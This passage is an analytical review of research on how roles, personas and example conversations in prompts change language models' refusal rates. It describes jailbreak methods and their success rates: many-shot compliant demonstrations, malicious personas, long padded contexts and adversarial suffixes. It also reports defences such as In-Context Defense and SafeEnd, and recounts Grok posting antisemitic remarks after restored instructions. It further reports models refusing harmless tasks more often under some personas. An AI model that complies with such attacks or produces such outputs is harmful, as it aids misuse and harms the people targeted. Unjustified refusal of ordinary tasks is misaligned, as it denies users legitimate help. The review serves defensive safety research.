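Even a perfect experiment could not fully separate the effect of a role from the effect of an instruction, because many roles imply duties. For example, telling a model that it is a safety monitor effectively instructs it to monitor safety. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona, and refusals of JailbreakBench attacks rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. In one case, the model refused to play an unrestricted character and explained that its purpose was to keep the environment safe for all users.

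In Hu and colleagues' tests, the longest description of the Safety Monitor persona increased refusal by 17.7 points and the shortest by only 8.9, so a comparison of roles needs prompts of similar length. Longer descriptions also contain more guidance, so the result doesn't show that length itself increases refusal.

Personas improved safety more in models whose developers had trained them more thoroughly to follow system prompts. In two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, refusals stayed at 0% whatever the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to that training, which they say contained no safety examples and erased what the original models had learned about refusing, so the persona had nothing to amplify. An exact zero could also mean that the scoring missed refusals that came after long reasoning. Reasoning itself doesn't prevent a benefit, since the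 model that gained most from the role prompt in Wang and colleagues' study was Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode.

Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with short personas and 66.3% with long ones. A developer who wants both safety and accuracy may therefore do better with a short role. A higher refusal rate under attack does not measure how many harmless requests a model in the role of a safety monitor would refuse.

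### Villains and other characters

A malicious role might make a model less safe. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to assign 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023. They asked it for negative remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score among repeated answers. They also measured the probability that the model would answer at all.

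| Persona | Toxicity | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The "bad person" persona raised toxicity to nearly six times the default. More surprisingly, the "normal person" persona, which has no malice in it, hardly changed toxicity but almost tripled the chance that the model would answer. Playing a businessperson quadrupled that chance. Much of the model's reluctance to answer seems to have come from its default role as an assistant, and almost any human character weakened it. The character's personality affected how toxic the answers were.

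The study's design makes the effect look large. The prompt told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy its style, so a model that gave an abusive answer as a "bad person" was also following instructions. The questions also asked for something negative. When the researchers instead had the model complete unfinished sentences, dictator personas scored only 0.16, compared with 0.09 for no persona, although the "bad person" still reached 0.42. Insults are also a different kind of harm from usable help with a crime, which is what most jailbreak benchmarks measure.

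Assigned characters still affect refusals in newer models, though less clearly. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The characters included the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At the start of a conversation, the models refused fewer of XSTest's unsafe questions and more of its safe ones when playing a character than when given no persona.

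The lower refusal rate overstates the danger, because the scoring counted any reply that engaged with the question as a non-refusal, even a joke or a digression. For example, when asked about shooting a politician, the smallest Gemma model, playing the office manager Michael Scott, said that the idea was to expose the politician and not to hurt anyone. This reply counted as a non-refusal, although it gave no help with violence. Other answers were worse, such as when the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, playing Lestat, began to answer a question about how to kill someone painfully.

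Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models given a persona initially refused fewer unsafe questions than models without one, but the difference shrank when the questions came later in conversations of up to about 100 rounds. The models also became worse at staying in character, so the most likely explanation is that the persona was affecting their responses less. A protective role could weaken in the same way, which would be a problem for developers who rely on one in long conversations, but the study did not test this. Refusals of safe questions rose during interviews about the character's life and fell during conversations about everyday tasks. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemini in the role of Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while Gemini with no persona explained where the cartoon character lives. Larger models showed smaller differences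 between the persona and no-persona conditions.

The direction of the effect also depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that a role tested on one model will have the same effect on another. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, used regression to estimate how personas changed refusal in four Chinese models. Most personas reduced refusals in Baidu's Ernie, while the effects in Tencent's Hunyuan were weak. In DeepSeek's model, some personas, including athletes, increased refusals, while historical dictators reduced them or had almost no effect.

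### Ordinary roles and harmless requests

Most roles that developers assign are neither protective nor malicious. Research on these roles has mainly measured how often models refuse harmless tasks, and it has found large, unjustified differences between roles. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's tests, one version of Google's Gemma refused 28.7% of the time as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On a set of questions about attitudes, GPT-4's refusal rate ranged from 22.8% as Rosa Luxemburg, the socialist revolutionary, to 97.9% as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician. GPT-4 typically explained that it could not answer as a real person, but that reason applied equally to both roles.

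Some of the variation may be desirable. Models given a fascist persona had an average refusal rate of 10.5%, the highest for any ideology, and a developer might welcome that. The variation between professions is harder to interpret. In all seven models, refusal rates varied more between specific professions than between paraphrases of "helpful assistant", but the professions refused most often differed from model to model. Whether a model will refuse more as a lawyer or as a nurse therefore depends on the model.

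The role usually matters less than the model and the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 demographic personas on 16 open models. The models had to do three tasks they should be willing to do: logical inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), rating politeness and rating offensiveness. The choice of model explained most of the variation in refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing of the prompt. Average refusal rates were 1.4% for logical inference and 14.7% for rating offensiveness.

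| Refusals when rating offensiveness | With a persona | Increase over no persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 87.4% | 12.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 17.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.2% | 13.2 points |

Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B refused almost nothing without a persona, so the persona caused nearly all of their refusals. Refusals nearly disappeared in later versions of Llama and Qwen, with a rate of 0.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and zero for Qwen2.5-32B. Gemma refused more in its second generation than in its first. Newer models are not necessarily better, and progress on this problem depends on what each developer trains for.

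Two details of the method make the results less certain. For the logical task, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked the model how, for example, a Muslim person would classify the sentences, rather than telling it that it was one. They also detected refusals by matching opening phrases, including a plain "no", which could also begin a genuine answer. These problems probably don't explain the large gaps on the offensiveness task, but they may explain small ones.

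None of this work on ordinary roles shows whether a professional role makes a model easier to jailbreak. A model that refuses to rate a rude comment when given the role of a "black person" might be no better at refusing harmful requests in that role. The results with fictional characters suggest that a role can even make a model refuse more safe questions and fewer unsafe ones.

### Grok's restored instructions

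Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

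During that time, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The restored old text led the bot to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. The text also contained the phrase "maximally based", slang for being unapologetically opinionated, which appears in the headline of Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology*. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

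KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is plausible as a description of what changed that night, since the same model behaved differently under different instructions. It is less convincing as a defence of the model, which still wrote the posts. Its safety training did not stop it from praising Hitler when it followed an instruction about tone. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, which are easier to fix than a model.

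The incident is not a controlled test of roles, because no one has published rates of harmful posts before and after the update, and the extremist posts Grok was answering were also part of its input. It does show why sorting prompts into roles and tasks can mislead developers. In a conversation among extremists, an instruction to match the tone effectively assigns the model a character, even though it looks like a harmless task.

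## What do example conversations do to refusal?

Developers and attackers can also use example conversations to show a model how an assistant behaves, instead of describing it. Examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests make harmful answers more likely, and the effect grows with the number of examples. Examples of refusals protect against some attacks. They help little when many compliant examples follow them, but in one study a single refusal placed after the request stopped nearly all attacks. Harmless examples reduce harmful answers in some models but not others.

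### Compliant demonstrations

A few examples of the assistant complying may have almost no effect on refusal, while twenty may have a large one. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks on GPT-4 using requests from AdvBench succeeded 0% of the time with no examples, 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty.

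Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, extended the test to hundreds of examples. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The researchers also measured how probable the model found particular harmful answers, and the results fitted a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is an average over requests, and it gets smaller as the harmful answers become more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the value falls as examples are added, and K is a floor. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, a value of 4 with ten examples (a probability of about 2%) would fall to 2 with forty examples (about 14%). A smooth decline on this scale can therefore look like a sudden jump in harmful answers. The law describes the probability of specific answers, so it doesn't directly give an attack success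 rate.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests that models learn to comply from examples the same way they learn any other task, which would make the effect hard to remove without damaging a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, meaning they learned faster from examples.

Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged, even when the training data included refusals after as many as ten compliant examples. In the illustration above, if C doubled, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short inputs, but not for one that accepts very long ones.

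These were models from 2023, and some newer ones resist much better. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four open models with up to 128 examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hardly changed, but Google's Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, complied with 22.4% of harmful requests with no examples and 68.3% after 16 harmless examples followed by 48 compliant ones. Any answer that a judge model did not classify as a refusal counted as compliance. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attack success also rises with the number and share of harmful examples in models that take images.

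### Refusing demonstrations before the request

Wei and colleagues (journal version 2026) also tested the opposite approach, which they call In-Context Defense. They paired one or two harmful requests from AdvBench with refusals written by Vicuna and placed these pairs before the user's message. They ran four automated attacks on up to four models.

| Attack success, no examples → two refusing examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
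|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix tuned on other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| Suffix tuned against the defence | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | not tested |
| Opening text tuned against the defence | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | not tested |

The defence was much weaker when the attacker could adapt to it. On the three open models, average attack success fell by 78% for suffixes tuned on other models, but only by 39% for suffixes tuned with the refusing examples in place. The examples and the test requests came from the same list, which probably helped the defence.

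Two example refusals worked at least as well as a self-reminder for every model and attack tested. However, Wei and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message and left out its second note, which probably made it weaker.

The refusing examples had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks. Vicuna's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, fell from 70.3 to 69.8, and GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation, also changed little. Neither benchmark was designed to test whether the model starts refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

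Example refusals gave much less protection when the attack itself consisted of compliant examples. Two refusals at the start of the context reduced the success rate of an attack with ten compliant examples on Vicuna from 87% to 56%. In Anil and colleagues' test with 205 compliant examples, refusals at the start reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%.

Wei and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a few examples can be enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering, with a small weight λ on the harmful one, and assume that examples change only the weights. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the fully harmful level, it is enough to have

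k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

compliant examples, where Δ measures how sharply the two ways of answering differ. For refusing examples, 1 − λ replaces λ. If λ is 1% and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 2.5 times as high for compliant examples as for refusing ones, because the model already favours safe answers. In this simple theory, however, the order of the examples makes no difference, and experiments show that it does.

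### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a single refusing example after the user's request. Their method, SafeEnd, always uses the same example, where a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. They base the method on an explanation of how compliant examples affect the model internally.

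Researchers measured how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represent a harmful request as examples accumulate. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 compliant examples before the same request and recorded the activations at its last token. They then plotted these activations on two axes computed from harmful and harmless prompts presented on their own. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved closer to the harmless prompts each time the number of examples increased, and with 16 it lay on their side.

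Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. If someone trained the model on the same N harmful examples, each example would push the weights in the direction that makes its harmful answer more likely. The researchers argue that reading the examples has nearly the same effect for the length of one conversation, without permanently changing the weights. Their formula for the resulting shift in the representation Z of a request x is

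ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i

where L_i is the model's prediction error on the harmful answer in example i, ∇ stands for the rate of change as the weights change, and η is the step size.

This first-order argument assumes that the representation changes smoothly with the weights and that the step is small enough to ignore higher-order terms. A shift that moves a request from the harmful side to the harmless side may not be that small. The derivation also defines the shifted representation as the one the model would have after a training step, so it assumes that context acts like training and does not prove it. The formula also divides by N. If every example contributes equally, 16 examples produce the same shift as one unless η grows with N, but the drift that the researchers set out to explain grows with the number of examples.

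On their account, a refusing example adds a push in the opposite direction:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

They suggest that one refusal can outweigh many compliant examples because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region, which makes the push towards it strong, but they did not measure this push. Applying the formula to the request itself is also a problem. In Llama and Qwen models, each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's representation, only the state from which the model begins its answer.

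Position made a very large difference, whatever the mechanism. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench requests under two attacks, one that uses many examples of compliance and one that escalates gradually over a conversation.

| Position of the refusing example | Many compliant examples | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|
| No refusing example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
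| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Across four attacks and two sets of requests, SafeEnd cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper's text gives 2.8% for Llama, but the figures in its table average 2.3%.) On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks that used many compliant examples succeeded only about 10% of the time without a defence and just over 4% with SafeEnd. Multi-turn attacks on these two models succeeded 36% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.0% with SafeEnd.

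The model may give more weight to the last text in its input, which would explain the effect of position without invoking fine-tuning. This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' results, in which written warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate of their 205-example attack from 61% to 2% without any examples of refusal.

SafeEnd appears to have only small side effects. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen's refusal rate on OKTest, which also uses harmless questions, doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. XSTest and OKTest consist of separate questions, so they don't measure how often SafeEnd makes a model refuse a reasonable request late in a long conversation.

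The paper's results also call for caution because it gives two figures for Qwen's undefended rate with 32 compliant examples. One part gives 39.5%, while another gives 22.0% and lists 39.5% as the rate for 256 examples. Chen and colleagues also leave more adaptive attackers to future work. Testing SafeEnd against such attackers would be valuable, because In-Context Defense lost about half its relative benefit when attackers could tune their suffixes against it.

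### Harmless and mixed demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested whether examples teach models only that "the assistant complies", in which case harmless examples would also make harmful answers more likely. They mixed harmless examples with examples of compliance with harmful requests, in different proportions. All four models responded differently to the two types, although the difference was tiny in gpt-oss-20b. In the other three, the result held whether the harmless examples came from ordinary chat, safe requests on sensitive topics, or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, so differences in topic or length are unlikely to explain it.

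The researchers then held the number of compliant examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the model

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_c + 1) + β₂ log(N_h + 1)

where N_c is the number of compliant examples and N_h the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples reduce compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | β₂ | Change in odds from adding 32 harmless examples |
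|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | −4%, not significant |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.032 | +12% |

The increase for gpt-oss-20b is doubtful. Its p-value of 0.011 comes from about 42,000 answers to only 1,404 different requests, so the answers are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples bring Gemma and Llama back to their usual persona as a helpful and harmless assistant. The experiment had no condition with the same amount of unrelated text, so it does not rule out that the longer context itself changed the models' behaviour. The harmless examples came before the compliant ones, so adding more harmless examples did not move the compliant ones further from the request.

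Training also affects how a model responds to harmless examples. An earlier version of OLMo, trained only on sample answers, became more likely to answer harmful requests as the number of harmless examples grew (β₂ = +0.092). The effect disappeared after the next stage of training, which used pairs of better and worse answers. This comparison covers only one model family.

The order of the examples affected compliance in every model except gpt-oss-20b. With 32 harmless and 32 compliant examples, putting the compliant ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle gave almost the same result as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether any compliant examples were placed close to the request.

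A defence that mixes refusing and harmless examples must also avoid making the model refuse ordinary questions. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) studied this in two models that answer questions about medical images. The harmful questions included requests for help faking an illness or committing insurance fraud.

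| Number of examples | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-Med v1** | | | | | |
| Harmful questions answered, refusing examples | 72.6% | 17.9% | 13.4% | 21.3% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary questions refused, refusing examples | 2.1% | 30.6% | 22.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Harmful questions answered, harmless examples | 72.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| **LLaVA-Med v1.5** | | | | | |
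| Harmful questions answered, refusing examples | 61.5% | 44.8% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary questions refused, refusing examples | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Harmful questions answered, harmless examples | 61.5% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that using more refusing examples reduces over-refusal. In the first model, going from four to sixteen examples lowered refusals of ordinary questions by 16 points, but it also raised answers to harmful ones by 19. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and ordinary questions was 25 points with no examples, 64 with four and 61 with sixteen. The first four examples therefore made the model more selective, and the next twelve mostly made it refuse both kinds of question less often. The study detected refusals by keywords, so it may have misclassified answers that mixed help with warnings.

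When only a few examples fit in the prompt, the researchers recommend mixing refusing and harmless ones in random order. Putting the refusing examples last gave the best protection but also the most over-refusal, while putting them first gave almost no protection. This matches the order effect in Dai and Patel's study.

### Length without compliant examples

Long contexts can change refusal even when they contain no compliant examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text. In Llama models, harmless or meaningless text led to about as many harmful answers as compliant examples did, and sometimes more. Attack success rose, fell and rose again as the context grew, whereas Anil and colleagues found a steady trend.

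Most of these tests also included an instruction designed to undermine the model's safety training, and the models largely resisted when given a safe instruction instead. The results therefore show that length can strengthen an existing attack, but not that length is enough by itself. The instruction may explain why harmless examples increased harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B in these tests but reduced them in Dai and Patel's study.

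Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, come closer to isolating the effect of length. They padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens and no adversarial instruction. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the results section. But Grok's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by that length, so it was refusing less but could not complete the tasks.

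## What happens when a system prompt and examples are combined?

Developers can put both a system prompt and a few example conversations before a request. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. In their results, examples weaken the task prompt on most models. The claim about role prompts is less well supported, because the role averages leave out a reasoning mode that the task averages include. SG-Bench's results also conflict with the overall pattern. Wang and colleagues propose Bayesian inference and diluted attention as explanations, but neither accounts for why examples would affect the two kinds of prompt differently.

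### Recalculating the interaction

Wang and colleagues define the effect of a set of examples F on a system prompt s as

Δ(s, F) = SafeRate(s with F) − SafeRate(s).

They predicted that Δ would be positive for role prompts and negative for task prompts. The table gives their results for the AdvBench requests under attack, with three examples in each case. The last two rows are recalculated from the rows for the individual models.

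| Change in safe rate, in points | Role + harmless | Role + refusing | Task + harmless | Task + refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average stated in the paper | +2.0 | +2.2 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
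| Mean of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Mean without the reasoning mode | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

The stated averages cover different sets of models. Both task averages include the reasoning mode, but the +2.2 for role prompts excludes it. The +2.0 matches only the mean of the three models that improved with harmless examples. Wang and colleagues treat the reasoning mode as an exception to their theory, which would be fair if they had also excluded it from the task averages. Across all five models, harmless examples raised the role prompt's average very little, and refusing examples lowered it by about a point.

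The recalculated results still support the weaker claim that examples combined better with this role prompt than with this task prompt, which doesn't mean that they made the role prompt stronger. Refusing examples hurt the task prompt more, or helped it less, than they did the role prompt on all five models, with an average difference of 7.8 points. For harmless examples the average difference was 6.7 points, but most of it came from Qwen-7B-Chat, and on Qwen3-8B they helped the task prompt more than the role prompt.

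Attack success was also already low with the role prompt alone, so adding examples could reduce it by only a few percentage points. On Pangu, harmless examples cut attack success from 5.1% to 0.8%, an 84% reduction. Examples of refusals cut it from 5.4% to 0.9% on Qwen-7B-Chat but raised it from 1.2% to 3.1% on Qwen3-8B. Each rate comes from 3,120 attack prompts, so changes of less than about one percentage point, such as those from harmless examples on Llama-2 and Qwen-7B-Chat, could easily be due to chance.

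The task prompt, which asked for safe answers, left two models easier to attack than no defence did when it was followed by harmless examples (a few everyday questions and answers). Qwen-7B-Chat's safe rate was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% with no defence, and Llama-2's was 83.0%, compared with 86.5%. The examples may have cancelled the task prompt's effect, or they may have made the models easier to attack in a way that the role prompt counteracted. Without a test of the examples alone, it is unclear which explanation is right.

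The paper's averages across all four sets of requests don't support the claim about role prompts either. The average change for the role prompt is −0.6 points with harmless examples and −0.9 with refusing ones, compared with −3.0 and −4.0 for the task prompt. The standard deviations range from 3.1 to 7.6 points, so the results vary much more between models and datasets than the averages suggest. Without the reasoning mode, harmless examples raise the role prompt's safe rate by 0.8 points, but more than three-quarters of that gain comes from Pangu, and the other three models gain 0.2 points on average.

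The task prompt's losses are also less consistent than the paper states. On the HarmBench requests, adding harmless examples lowered the task prompt's safe rate by 14.2 points on Qwen-7B-Chat but raised it by 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B. The average change over the five models was −3.3 points.

### The conflict with SG-Bench

In SG-Bench, Mou and colleagues tested one combination under attack, labelled in their results as the role prompt with few-shot examples. The examples were harmless, but they appeared to cause harmful answers. Wang and colleagues present their findings as a refinement of SG-Bench and say that this effect applies only to task prompts, but SG-Bench's figures don't fit that reading.

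| Failure rate under attack | Role prompt | Labelled "role prompt + few-shot" | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.4% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 18.6% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 21.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 22.3% | 22.6% | 30.8% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 13.6% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

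If the label is right, harmless examples raised the failure rate on all ten open models and removed about two-thirds of the role prompt's average benefit. Wang and colleagues report the opposite for role prompts.

The label may be wrong, though. The failure rates in the column with examples are within one point of the task prompt's on seven of the 13 models, and within one point of the role prompt's on only two. Mou and colleagues may have added the examples to the task prompt. Or the examples may have cancelled the role prompt's effect, which would also give rates close to the task prompt's on the open models, where the task prompt performed about as badly as no prompt. Apart from the label, neither the paper's text nor the instructions that Mou and colleagues published with their code name the system prompt used with the examples.

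SG-Bench contradicts Wang and colleagues even if the label is wrong. In that case, examples lowered the task prompt's mean failure rate from 22.2% to 20.1%, and the rate fell on ten of the 13 models. It fell by 8.3 points on Qwen-7B-Chat, whereas Wang and colleagues found that harmless examples raised attack success on the same model by 21.2 points. The studies used different examples, system prompts and judges, and any of these could explain the opposite results.

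### Examples as evidence about a persona

For role prompts, Wang and colleagues borrow an idea that Sang Michael Xie and others proposed in 2022. A model learns from texts of many kinds during pre-training, and it treats the text in its context as evidence about which kind it is now continuing. The theory calls this hidden property a concept, θ. Here, θ could be the persona of a safe assistant or an unsafe one. After k examples, each with a request xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, the probability of each concept is

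P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ).

The formula is easier to use with odds. Suppose a role prompt makes the odds of a safe persona over an unsafe one 9 to 1. If a refusal is three times as likely to come from the safe persona, each refusing example triples the odds. Three examples raise them to 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, and the probability of the unsafe persona falls from 10% to 0.4%. If the odds started at 99 to 1, the same examples would lower that probability by less than one percentage point. The theory is therefore compatible with small gains from adding examples to a strong role prompt.

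The effect of harmless examples is harder to explain this way. A safe persona and an unsafe one would both say that the capital of France is Paris, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. Yet Pangu gained slightly more from harmless examples than from examples of refusals, and Qwen3-8B improved with harmless examples but got worse with examples of refusals.

A defender of the theory could reply that the ratio is above 1, because a polite, accurate answer may be somewhat more typical of a conventional assistant than of a villain. Dai and Patel suggest something similar for the two models in which harmless examples reduced harmful answers. With a ratio of 1.3, three examples would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 20 to 1. But examples of refusals should help more than harmless ones, and on Pangu and Qwen3-8B they didn't. The theory also fits almost any result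 if researchers choose the ratio after seeing the result. They could instead measure the ratio on an open model by comparing the probability of each example answer under a safe persona and under an unsafe one.

A more serious problem is that the formula should apply to task prompts as well as roles. A task prompt that asks for safe answers should also make safe behaviour more likely, and refusing examples should multiply those odds in the same way. Instead, refusing examples lowered the task prompt's safe rate on four of the five models. Treating examples as temporary fine-tuning doesn't explain this result either, because it also predicts that refusing examples make a model more likely to refuse.

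Wang and colleagues also predicted that the role prompt's gains would grow with the number of examples. They used three examples in every combined condition, so they never tested this prediction. Like Wei and colleagues' theory, the formula does not account for the order of the examples.

Resisting a rival character can't be the only way that a safe role and examples protect Pangu. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an attack that gives the model an amoral character to play, and suggest that the safe role and the refusing examples together resist this rival identity. Without a defence, attacks on Pangu succeeded 15.7% of the time on average, and the three templates that don't assign a character accounted for 8.8 of those points. The role prompt and harmless examples together cut the total to 0.8%, so they must have stopped at least nine-tenths of the successful attacks that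 involved no rival character.

Some evidence suggests that models infer personas from examples in other settings. *RAGs to Riches* (2025), a paper on role-playing from a few examples, reports confirmation that language models implicitly reason in a Bayesian way. But a model that infers how a character speaks may not use the same process to decide whether to refuse.

An experiment by Dai and Patel shows that a model can learn the format of example answers without learning to comply. They gave models 32 harmless and 32 compliant examples in which every answer began with the same phrase. Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals with the phrase from its examples, "Answer:". Gemma 4 31B, whose examples used a more obliging phrase, copied it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals, so it seems to have ignored the style of the examples when it refused. A Bayesian theory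 can allow for these results by treating format and compliance as separate concepts, but a theory based on a single "safe persona" is too simple to explain them.

### Does attention to the instruction become diluted?

For task prompts, Wang and colleagues turn to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The attention weights add up to 1, so additional text competes with the instruction for weight. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have total length L_F, their bound on the expected weight of the instruction is

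E[α_instr] = O(L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)).

The O means the weight is at most proportional to the fraction. The task prompt has 26 words, and the harmless example printed in the paper has 25. With three examples of that length, the fraction is 26/101, or about 26%, for the task prompt and 22/97, or about 23%, for the 22-word role prompt. The role prompt should therefore lose slightly more attention than the task prompt, yet it held up better.

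The fraction also leaves out the user's message, and the attack templates can be much longer than the system prompts. With a 200-word attack, adding the examples lowers the task prompt's share of the words from 11.5% to 8.6% and the role prompt's share from 9.9% to 7.4%. Both shares fall by about a quarter, much less than the formula suggests.

Dilution lowers the weight on the attack as well as the weight on the system prompt. In the proof, the relevance scores of the existing tokens stay fixed while new tokens increase the total by which every score is divided. Both weights therefore fall by the same proportion, so dilution alone wouldn't explain why the attack wins.

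The position of the instruction doesn't explain the difference either. Wang and colleagues argue that role prompts keep their influence because the first tokens in a sequence receive extra attention, while examples push task instructions into the middle, where models tend to overlook them. But they define the input as the system prompt, then the examples, then the request, so role prompts and task instructions both come first, and any advantage of that position should protect both.

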